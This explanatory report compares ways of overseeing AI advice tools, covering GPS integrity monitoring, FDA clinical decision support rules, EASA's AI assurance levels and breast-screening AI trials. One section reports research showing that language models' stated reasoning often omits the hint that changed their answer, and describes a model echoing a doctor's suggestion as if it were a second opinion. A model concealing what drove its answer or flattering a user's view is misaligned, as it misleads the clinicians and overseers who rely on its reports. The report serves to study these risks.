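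Some of the conditions are easier for users to notice than others. A receiver alerts the pilot when RAIM is lost, and a database has an expiry date, but no on-screen warning appears when a pilot uses a forecast for the wrong purpose. Disagreement between sources is even less reliable as a trigger, because pilots discover it only if they have already looked at a second source. A rule requiring a check when sources disagree therefore has no effect unless another rule requires people to compare them.

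By these criteria, a pilot would need to check every answer from the chatbot that reported a route free of ice below 9,000 feet. No system comparable to RAIM warns the pilot when an answer is unreliable, a new forecast may have come out since the chatbot retrieved the old one, and the maker may have changed the chatbot since the last flight. Climbing into severe ice can also leave a small aircraft with few ways to escape.

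### When sources disagree or one is missing

A compulsory check also needs a rule for what happens next. The aviation cases give different instructions.

| Case | If the check reveals a conflict | If the confirming source or monitor is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPS with RAIM, instrument flight | Treat the GPS position as advisory and navigate by another approved system; abandon an approach | Monitor the other system; if the loss is predictable, rely on other approved equipment, re-route, delay or cancel |
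| GPS without RAIM, visual flight | Be suspicious of the GPS position | Do not rely on GPS alone |
| Waypoint from a database | Do not use it until full verification against published data | Do not use it |
| Icing map under the 2007 scheme | Follow the official forecast | Do not base the decision on the map |
| Weather broadcast to the cockpit | Use the most recent data from the most authoritative source | Do not rely on the broadcast alone |

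The instruction "do not use it" for a waypoint that cannot be verified is an inference from the order to verify before use. The last cell for the icing map is also an inference.

The rule for cockpit weather combines two standards, authority and recency, that can conflict. An official briefing from 40 minutes ago might describe a gap in a line of storms, while a five-minute-old commercial image shows the gap closed. The rule doesn't settle which to follow, though a pilot can call a controller or a flight service specialist for a newer official report. Until then, the pilot would be wise to assume that the gap has closed.

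The sources a pilot may fall back on also depend on what the pilot can see. In its draft guidance for inspectors, the FAA said that if no approved weather report is available, the pilot of a charter flight under visual rules may rely on their own observation or that of another competent person. For instrument flights, the observation generally has to come from the airport the aircraft is using. A pilot in cloud cannot check a report against the view from the window, as a pilot in clear air can.

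### Why warnings and all-clears need different rules

Pilots may have to respond to information they can't confirm. Several FAA rules then allow a warning to count for more than an all-clear.

The clearest case concerns temporary flight restrictions, which close an area of airspace, for example around a large fire. The FAA classes restrictions shown on a cockpit display as advisory information and tells pilots to contact controllers or flight service to verify them. It also tells pilots to stay clear of any area the display shows as restricted, so they need to avoid the area even if the restriction is unconfirmed. If the display shows no restriction, that is not enough reason to fly through an area without checking.

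Weather forecasts use a similar convention. AIRMETs for the mainland United States show conditions at intervals of up to three hours. If the maps for now and for six hours ahead show no hazard but the map for three hours ahead does, pilots should assume that the hazard lasts nearly the whole six hours, from just after the first map until just before the last. Specialists who brief pilots by telephone also have a standard phrase, "VFR flight not recommended", for days when visual flight looks doubtful, but the standard briefing has no phrase for recommending a flight.

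A simple calculation explains the asymmetry. Let L be the harm from meeting the hazard and C the cost of avoiding it. It is worth acting on an unconfirmed warning if

chance that the warning is right × L > C

and worth relying on an unconfirmed all-clear only if

chance that the all-clear is wrong × L < C.

Suppose that a detour means a loss of 1 unit and flying into severe ice means a loss of 1,000. Heeding a warning that is right only one time in 20 still prevents an average loss of 50 units, so the pilot should take the detour. Relying on an all-clear that is right 99 times in 100 leaves an average loss of 10 units, which is more than the detour, so the pilot should not rely on it unless it is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. A tool can therefore be far too unreliable to approve and still be useful as a source of warnings.

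A one-sided rule would have suited the icing map of 2007. Pilots could have used the map to add areas of icing to the official forecast, but never to remove any. They would have gained the map's extra warnings, but could not have used it to fly through clear air that the forecast wrongly marked as icy.

The approach works only if caution is safe. A pilot who is short of fuel may face more danger from a detour than from a doubtful icing warning. An unconfirmed allergy warning may lead a doctor to withhold an antibiotic that a patient urgently needs. In such cases L and C are both large, so the chance that the warning is right matters a great deal. The rule also becomes burdensome if the tool raises many false warnings.

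It is also difficult to use a tool's warnings without being influenced by where it gives none. A pilot who looks at a map that marks ice in blue also sees the blank areas, and may assume they are free of ice. An authority that wants pilots to use only the warnings could require a display that shows only where the tool adds a hazard to the official forecast.

### Do AI tools have anything like RAIM?

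An AI tool with a reliable integrity monitor could follow the GPS rule, with users checking its answers only when the monitor raised an alarm or stopped working. RAIM, the GPS integrity monitor, is a standard for judging candidate monitors. It uses spare measurements with an exact geometrical relationship between them, so disagreement is evidence of a fault. It also has a set limit for each phase of flight and warns the pilot when it cannot check for faults.

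A statement of confidence does not meet that standard. UCAR's *Icing Products (CIP/FIP)* describes the icing map's output as a calibrated probability, meaning that ice should be present in about 60% of the places where the map gives a 60% chance. This is useful information about the weather when the system is working properly, but it would not necessarily reveal that a radar feed had failed. When a chatbot says it is 95% sure, that number comes from the same system as the answer, so whatever caused an error in the answer may affect the number too.

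Asking the same question several times comes closer to RAIM. If a model gives three different altitudes for the base of the ice, at least two are wrong, and the user has good reason to open the forecast. But the repeated answers all come from one model, whereas RAIM compares signals from separate satellites. If the model misreads an abbreviation in the forecast the same way each time, all three answers will agree and be wrong, just as counterfeit GPS signals can be consistent with each other and still give a false position. A second model may help if it does not make the same mistakes.

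The experiments on AI-written code show that a model's own check differs from an outside one. Models that wrote tests from faulty code tended to accept the fault, while FORGE's separate proof tools caught failures that simpler checks had missed. Those tools did not all catch the same problems, so one outside check may not be enough.

Code suits this kind of monitoring because engineers can specify exactly what it must do, and the specification serves the same purpose as the spare satellite. Some advice to pilots can also be specified exactly. For the icing question, ordinary software could read the altitudes and boundaries directly from the AIRMET's coded data and compare them with the chatbot's answer. It could raise one alarm if they differed and another if the AIRMET was missing or out of date. ForeFlight's ClearNotams partly does this by falling back on the original notice, though the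 protection depends on how many bad translations the system detects.

Open-ended advice is much harder to monitor. If a pilot asks a chatbot whether anything about a flight looks unwise, there are no separate figures to check the answer against. If the monitor raises no alarm, that shows little more than that it detected no contradiction.

Even a fairly good monitor can let through more errors than routine checking does. Take the earlier example of a tool that gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000, with a human check that catches 90% of the errors it examines. Checking everything takes 50 hours at three minutes each and leaves 2 errors. Suppose instead that a monitor flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers, along with 50 correct ones, and people check only those 65. The work falls to three and a quarter hours, but 6.5 errors remain on average. The human check misses 1.5 of the flagged errors, and the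 5 that the monitor missed reach the decision unchecked.

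## The case for relying on a professional who can review the reasons

In the United States, some medical software needs no approval because a clinician can review the reasons for its advice. The clinician is the approved source, and nobody has to compare the software's answer with a second one. This is quicker than confirming each result, but it depends on how much a trained person can learn from reading an explanation.

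### The four criteria in the Cures Act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which amended the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that software meeting all of four criteria is not a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

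1. **The software does not analyse medical images or signals.** A program that reads an X-ray, a heart trace or a genetic sequence remains a device. So does one that analyses a "pattern", meaning repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not.
2. **It works with medical information.** This includes symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and published studies. A program may therefore use a radiologist's written report, though not the scan itself.
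3. **It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional** about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Nurses and pharmacists count as well as doctors, but patients and their carers do not. The FDA takes this criterion to exclude software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.
4. **It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations**, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

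Congress also let the health secretary reverse an exemption and bring software back under device law, after a period for public comment. To do so, the secretary must find that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The fourth criterion concerns the maker's intent and what the software makes possible, but it doesn't require clinicians to review anything. By contrast, a nuclear engineer who uses an unverified program under NQA-1 must verify its results in each application.

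### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final interpretation of the criteria in 2022 and loosened it in January 2026 without seeking public comment, according to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026), although the statute had not changed.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Single recommendation** | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
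| **Risk scores** | Fail criterion 3 | No general exclusion; the FDA will tolerate some long-range scores but not a prediction for the next 24 hours |
| **Time-critical decisions** | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| **Automation bias** | More likely with a single answer or an urgent decision | More likely with an urgent decision |
| **Explanation of the method** | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

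The change on single recommendations matters most. The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the complaint that the old rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The complaint has some force, because adding two inferior drugs to a list gives the doctor more to read without making the first drug any safer.

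However, the FDA justified the old rule in its 2022 text by arguing that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In the 2026 text, the FDA still warns about automation bias but drops this argument. Both versions cite only one source on the subject, the same 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings about time-critical decisions, so the FDA did not cite new evidence for the change.

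The new policy is also less secure than a true exemption. As Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute but chosen not to enforce it for these products. They are still legally devices, and a future FDA could presumably start enforcing it without any action by Congress. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so in practice the developer decides when there is only one reasonable option. That decision is itself a clinical judgement that the doctor may want to question.

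### What the software must disclose

The FDA recommends that makers satisfy the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they developed and tested it, and what data it is based on. The output should also show the facts about the individual patient that are relevant to the recommendation, and flag any that are missing or look wrong. In the 2026 version, the FDA added a warning against information overload and asked makers to put the most relevant information first.

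In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on what it discloses to the doctor. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, explains how it selected them, summarises the strength of each and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the closest matches.

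A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it still counts as a device, partly because it does not show the doctor which variables influenced its advice.

The FDA sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software, and it does not say that the cancer program is more accurate than the other two. The maker should describe how well the software performed in studies, and the clinician decides whether that performance is good enough.

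### An antibiotic and an alarm

Suppose a doctor is treating a woman in hospital for pneumonia. She is stable, and the doctor has time to consider which antibiotic to give. A program recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. It gives the name and date of the guideline it used, lists her symptoms, notes that she has had no antibiotics or hospital stays in the past three months, and warns that the allergy field in her record is empty. The doctor asks her about allergies, learns that penicillin once made her throat swell, and chooses a different drug.

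One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to regulate such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate. If the guideline offered two equally good drugs, the program could list both and meet the third criterion without this exception. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to identify the bacteria, it would be a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

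That night the woman's blood pressure falls. A second program combines her temperature, heart rate and blood results and raises an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection that could kill her within the hour. The FDA treats this program as a device, and would do so even if a full list of reasons appeared beside the alarm, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review them. The hospital can still use a sepsis alarm, but its maker must follow the device rules.

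The FDA defines urgency fairly broadly. It classes a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical even if it uses daily readings. For back pain, the FDA accepts software that chooses a care pathway for a chronic case, but not for an injury that may need immediate treatment.

But the test is how much time the clinician has, not how much harm a mistake could do. A poor decision about chemotherapy or a lung transplant can kill a patient, yet the FDA exempts the cancer program and will not enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a transplant. Some tools can therefore be used in safety-critical decisions without FDA approval because those decisions are not urgent.

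### Speed, judgement and liability

Supporters of the lighter rules want useful tools to reach doctors sooner. Martin Makary, FDA commissioner when the guidance came out, said that the agency should "get out of the way" of decision-support tools that doctors find useful, as Mondaq reports. Makers of exempt programs can also update them to follow new guidelines without first asking the FDA. Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry about the change in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, but even they see reason for cautious enthusiasm, given how hard it is for many Americans to get care.

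The second argument is that clinicians already weigh imperfect advice routinely. Doctors consult textbooks and colleagues without the FDA approving either, and they can examine the patient, which the software cannot. In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes AI as "an augmenting tool that complements human judgment" and adds that physicians need enough information about a tool, such as its data sources and how the evidence is graded, to make sound decisions with it.

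Supporters can also point out that doctors already have a reason to check advice before following it, because they may be sued if bad advice leads them to harm a patient. A commentary for clinicians, KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), agrees that the new guidance returns liability to the physician but objects that "influence is harder to regulate than responsibility". An overloaded doctor may gradually leave more of a decision to the software while remaining legally responsible for it.

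Doctors are trying to shift some of that liability to the companies that make the software. In November 2026 the AMA resolved to seek laws that make the vendor liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation. This second request suggests that doctors fear being sued for overruling the software as well as for following it. If so, liability may encourage them to agree with it. A month earlier, groups representing healthcare providers had urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their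 comments concerned regulated devices, but the argument applies at least as strongly to exempt software, which no regulator has examined.

Goodman and Morgan, who research clinical safety at the University of Maryland, expect many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA clearance under the old policy to reach clinics without it. They don't think explainable output is enough to make these tools safe. Somebody has to find out how much information to give a doctor, when and in what form, because too little may hide a diagnosis, while too much may bury the important detail or lead to unnecessary tests. They also point to programs that question a patient before the visit and pass the doctor a summary. The doctor can review the reasoning in the summary but did not hear the conversation behind it.

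### Reasons from the tool are not a second source

The pneumonia case went well because the program flagged a missing fact and the doctor got it from the patient. Suppose instead that the program wrongly reports that she has had no recent antibiotics. Another hospital gave her amoxicillin last month, but its records never reached this one. The program applies the guideline correctly to the data it has and recommends amoxicillin again. Every step of its explanation makes sense, so a doctor could read it carefully and find nothing wrong. Asking the patient what she took last month would reveal the mistake in seconds.

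An explanation can reveal a bad inference, such as applying a children's dose to an adult, but it is much less likely to reveal a false fact the program supplied or a fact it left out. Reviewing reasons is therefore a weaker check than independent confirmation.

The earlier example of a tool that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 uses shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 8 of the 20 errors are visible in the tool's reasons, and the other 12 come from false or missing facts that the reasons do not expose. (The split is invented.)

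| Check | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Review of reasons that catches 90% of visible errors | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Perfect review of reasons | 8 | 12 |
| Independent source that catches 90% of all errors | 18 | 2 |

More careful reading cannot get the total below 12. The only way to do so is to bring in information from outside the tool.

Clinicians often look beyond the tool's reasons by opening the guideline, examining the patient or calling the pharmacy. The FDA's recommended disclosures, which include named sources and warnings about missing data, make this easier. A doctor who reached a diagnosis before looking at the screen can also compare it with the tool's answer. So the same exempt program may get a thorough independent check from one doctor and a glance from another, and the law treats both uses alike. Experiments can test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors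 in practice.

### Are a language model's reasons the real ones?

A conventional program that matches a patient to a guideline can display the rule that produced its answer. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by generating likely text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the percentages are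 weak evidence about a current clinical tool. But the experiment shows that a model can write out plausible reasoning and omit what changed its answer.

A similar omission could easily mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor types, "I think this is viral. Do you agree?" The model agrees and cites the patient's mild fever and clear chest, but not the doctor's suggestion. If that suggestion led the model to agree, the doctor could mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion. Asking without suggesting a diagnosis would be a better test.

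A model's reasons can be useful even if they are not the real cause of its answer. If a model recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor can check the kidney results and the drug's official label. If both support the lower dose, it doesn't much matter how the model arrived at it. A mismatch between the stated reasons and the real cause is a greater problem when the recommendation depends on weighing many findings, because no single fact settles the matter and the doctor has to trust the model's account of what counted most.

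The FDA has not yet settled how to deal with these models. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices in August. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. It considers assessing a model somewhat as medical boards assess a doctor, by testing its knowledge and reasoning instead of every situation it might meet. This approach would examine the tool itself and, according to Mondaq's commentary, would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

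### Europe and Britain

The European Union does not exempt software because a clinician can review its reasons. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent certification body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, up to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration in health. The European rule therefore covers slow but dangerous decisions, which the American test of urgency does not cover.

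The EU and the US can classify the same function differently. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of software that can be exempt. The European approach gives doctors more assurance about such a tool, but small developers have to pay for an assessment, and patients may wait longer for an improvement.

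Britain also regulates much decision-support software as a device. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has been studying how to assess language models. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and the regulator work through problems such as how to detect and limit a language model's fabricated statements, or hallucinations, using real products. The first group of products included a tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines and one from Philips that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report. The FDA's 2026 guidance treats a similar radiology tool, which summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis, in the same way as the antibiotic program.

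## The case for approving the tool in proportion to reliance

Cross-checking a tool's output and reviewing its reasons are both weak protection when the tool's job is to notice things. If a camera system shows no other aircraft nearby, the pilot can confirm that only by searching the sky, and an empty screen comes with no reasons to review. But an authority can test the system by flying it past many aircraft and counting how many it misses. The case for approval is that authorities should collect this kind of evidence before people rely on a tool, and ask for more of it when more depends on the tool being right.

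Testing can reveal errors that no single user would see often enough to recognise. Suppose a tool fails once in 500 uses. A pilot who uses it twice a week will see a failure about once every five years, and will probably have learned to trust it long before then. An evaluation of 50,000 recorded cases should contain about 100 failures, which may be enough to show whether they cluster in fog, at dusk or over cities.

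An authority can also base approval on how people actually use a tool. If pilots rely heavily on a summary of notams, the authority can require stronger evidence for it, however it is labelled. The maker of a low-risk tool would not need as much evidence as the maker of a flight control computer.

### EASA's four levels of AI

EASA is building its rules for AI around this principle. Its framework sorts systems into four levels, from background analysis to advanced automation, by how much authority a person hands over to them. Most of the examples below come from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article for drone pilots, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest concept paper.

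| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that processes sensor data |
| **1A** | Improves what a person can perceive | AI-enhanced weather radar |
| **1B** | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Suggestions for a better route |
| **2A** | Acts automatically to help a person reach their goal, under that person's supervision | Adjustments to the autopilot |
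| **2B** | Works with a person towards a shared goal, as a teammate | Handling several air traffic control tasks while a controller oversees them |
| **3A** | Decides and acts, while a person at a distance can step in when alerted | A delivery drone with a remote supervisor |
| **3B** | Decides and acts with no person involved | The same drone with no supervisor |

Under this scheme, the chatbot that reports ice on a route would be at Level 1A. It would be at Level 1B if it recommended an altitude, and at Level 2 if it could change the flight plan itself while the pilot watched.

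The level describes a system's authority, which is different from how much its user relies on it. A chatbot stays at Level 1 whether its user opens the official forecast every time or never. The level is also a poor guide to danger, since bad advice at Level 1B can kill people and a Level 3 system might only sort luggage. EASA therefore rates the possible harm separately and uses both ratings to decide how much evidence to ask for.

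EASA may not approve AI at the higher levels for many years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the agency expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

### What the November 2025 proposal would require

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules would put the European Union's AI Act into effect in aviation and, according to EASA, prepare for the use of AI in areas that the Act does not yet cover. The proposal covers Level 1 AI (assistance) and Level 2 AI (cooperation and teaming).

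The applicant would start with a risk assessment. As 120magl describes it, the applicant assigns each hazard to one of five classes, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), estimates its likelihood, and derives an assurance level that determines how much evidence is needed. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that steers an aircraft along taxiways might fall in class H3, and its developer would then have to test it rigorously and provide a fallback.

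The developer would also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the training and test data represent those conditions. Halldale quotes EASA as requiring independence between data sets, so that a developer cannot test a model on the examples it learned from. Once the system is in service, the organisation using it would have to track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records.

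Another set of requirements concerns the people who use the system. An assistant that suggests how to keep two aircraft apart would have to explain its suggestion to the air traffic controller and let the controller override it at once. For a system that works as a teammate, the proposal also covers shared awareness of the situation, how tasks pass between person and machine, and how the two handle errors, because each has to keep track of what the other is doing.

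120magl lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning while in use, known as online learning
- hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit reasoning, where the effect on safety is high
- AI verification tools without independent human checks.

EASA confirmed the substance of the first two to Halldale, saying that it was initially limiting how critical an AI system may be, and that a model may learn only offline, with each update going through a controlled and documented process. The exclusion of verification tools rests on 120magl's summary. It would fit with how hard it is to confirm an AI's report that code has no faults.

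More reliance calls for more evidence, but these exclusions set a limit on reliance beyond which EASA would not accept the system under these rules at all.

### How much testing is enough?

Engineers can trace each line of conventional software to a requirement, but they cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from the examples used to train it. EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", which is evidence that the training data were correct, complete and representative, and that the model works on cases outside that data.

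EASA uses the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the AI should handle. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA calls it a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. If nobody can trace an output to a rule, the developer can at least show that the tests covered the conditions in which it arose.

Covering those conditions is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes how EASA asks for evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. The paper suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking which ones contain data. Suppose eight factors affect a traffic detector, such as distance, sun angle, haze and the size of the other aircraft. If the developer splits each into 10 ranges, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, boxes. Most will contain no test flights, so the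 developer has to argue that the system behaves similarly in neighbouring boxes.

Simply running the system for a long time doesn't solve the problem either. Statisticians have a useful approximation for a run of independent cases in which nothing went wrong. With 95% confidence,

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an error.

Aviation's strictest target, "extremely improbable", means less than one failure in a billion hours of operation. A developer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that by experience alone. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take 300 years to accumulate those hours. For a target of one failure in 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough. This is one good reason for EASA to begin with less critical systems, where testing can come much closer to showing that a system meets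 its target.

### The June 2026 concept paper and the missing second proposal

On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, a non-binding document that sets out its thinking ahead of rules, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also covers large language models and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality.

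The draft's most contentious idea is probably "net safety benefit". Certifiers traditionally assess what happens when a system fails and don't count the accidents it prevents. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer could instead qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its risks would otherwise require. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum, and an EASA board would decide each case.

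The traffic detector shows the appeal of this approach. Pilots sometimes fail to see other aircraft, so a detector that catches half of the ones they miss could save lives, and pilots can still look out for themselves if it breaks. Requiring very expensive evidence might keep it out of small aircraft. But the case for a lower assurance level depends on pilots continuing to look out as carefully as before. If they look less, they will be worse off when the detector fails than if they had never had it, and some of the benefit that justified the lower level will be lost.

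The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, and that systems whose workings nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against granting AI even limited operational authority, which conflicts with Level 2 as well as Level 3.

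None of this is law yet. EASA closed comments on the November 2025 proposal on 10 March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it had not published its responses by 10 September, and a second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. The industry standard that developers would use to show compliance is also late. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found in October that the joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

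### Waiting for the first certified system

In the meantime, EASA can approve individual products through special conditions, which are requirements for a technology that the existing rules do not cover. It issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022.

A visual traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean was expected to be the first product to pass certification. Daedalean developed a version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, with the avionics maker Avidyne, and has another for helicopters. It sought certification at level C, the third most demanding of aviation's five software levels, with EASA and the FAA reviewing the system at the same time.

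The expected date of the first certification has slipped repeatedly. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that its framework made a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected date. That autumn, AOPA noted that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Soudain later said that an AI traffic detector might get its certificate early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

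That date has also passed, apparently without a certificate. In its September 2026 paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA still described AI assistance to aircrew as being explored, and it listed no certified system among its recent results. The delay may be partly because the process is new, since Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that nobody had tested the new concepts in practice before its project. Still, the delay suggests that approval can take a long time even for a system with one narrow task.

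*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, requires developers to meet the authority's existing standards until it issues standards for AI. AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features must be reliable and robust and have fail-safe modes. Where a developer can't show compliance because no suitable standard exists, the authority accepts a safety case supported by rigorous trials. This is stricter than EASA's plan because it doesn't relax requirements for AI, but it doesn't rule out the most critical uses in advance.

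### Breast screening: the second look that did not help

Breast screening provides much better evidence of how a tool can qualify for a larger role, because researchers have tried AI in several roles and counted the cancers detected. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discuss any case that either finds suspicious.

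In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, the first computer-aided detection program for mammography, as an advisory tool. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then switch on the program's marks and look again at those spots. On paper, the program could only add warnings, because a mark could lead the radiologist to recall a woman for more tests, but the absence of a mark was not a reason to cancel a recall.

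The early evidence looked promising. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, collected earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer. Reviewers judged that 115 of these showed enough to justify a recall, and the program marked the cancer in 77% of them. The study measured what the program could detect, but not what a radiologist would do with its marks, most of which fall on healthy tissue in ordinary screening.

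*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which began using computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before the software was introduced and 87.2% after, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The rate of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms to 4.20.

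*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered some 626,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 who worked both with and without the software, detection was worse with it. These results answer much of the objection that the earlier evidence came from early versions, used on film by radiologists who were still learning.

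Neither study was a randomised trial, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But both studies were large and found that the software brought little or no benefit, by which time it was in routine use across the country. An approval based on how well a tool detects things can evidently miss what happens when people use it.

### Letting AI replace a reading

Later trials tested a newer generation of AI in a larger role. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman got all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations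 of readers on the same women. Two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the AI 261, and the AI alone 246. Even when the AI was the only reader, radiologists decided whether to recall the women it flagged.

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram. One read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

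Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in 2023, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found in the full trial in 2025. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the number of interval cancers, the outcome the trial was designed to test, in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, so they include cancers that screening missed.

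| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

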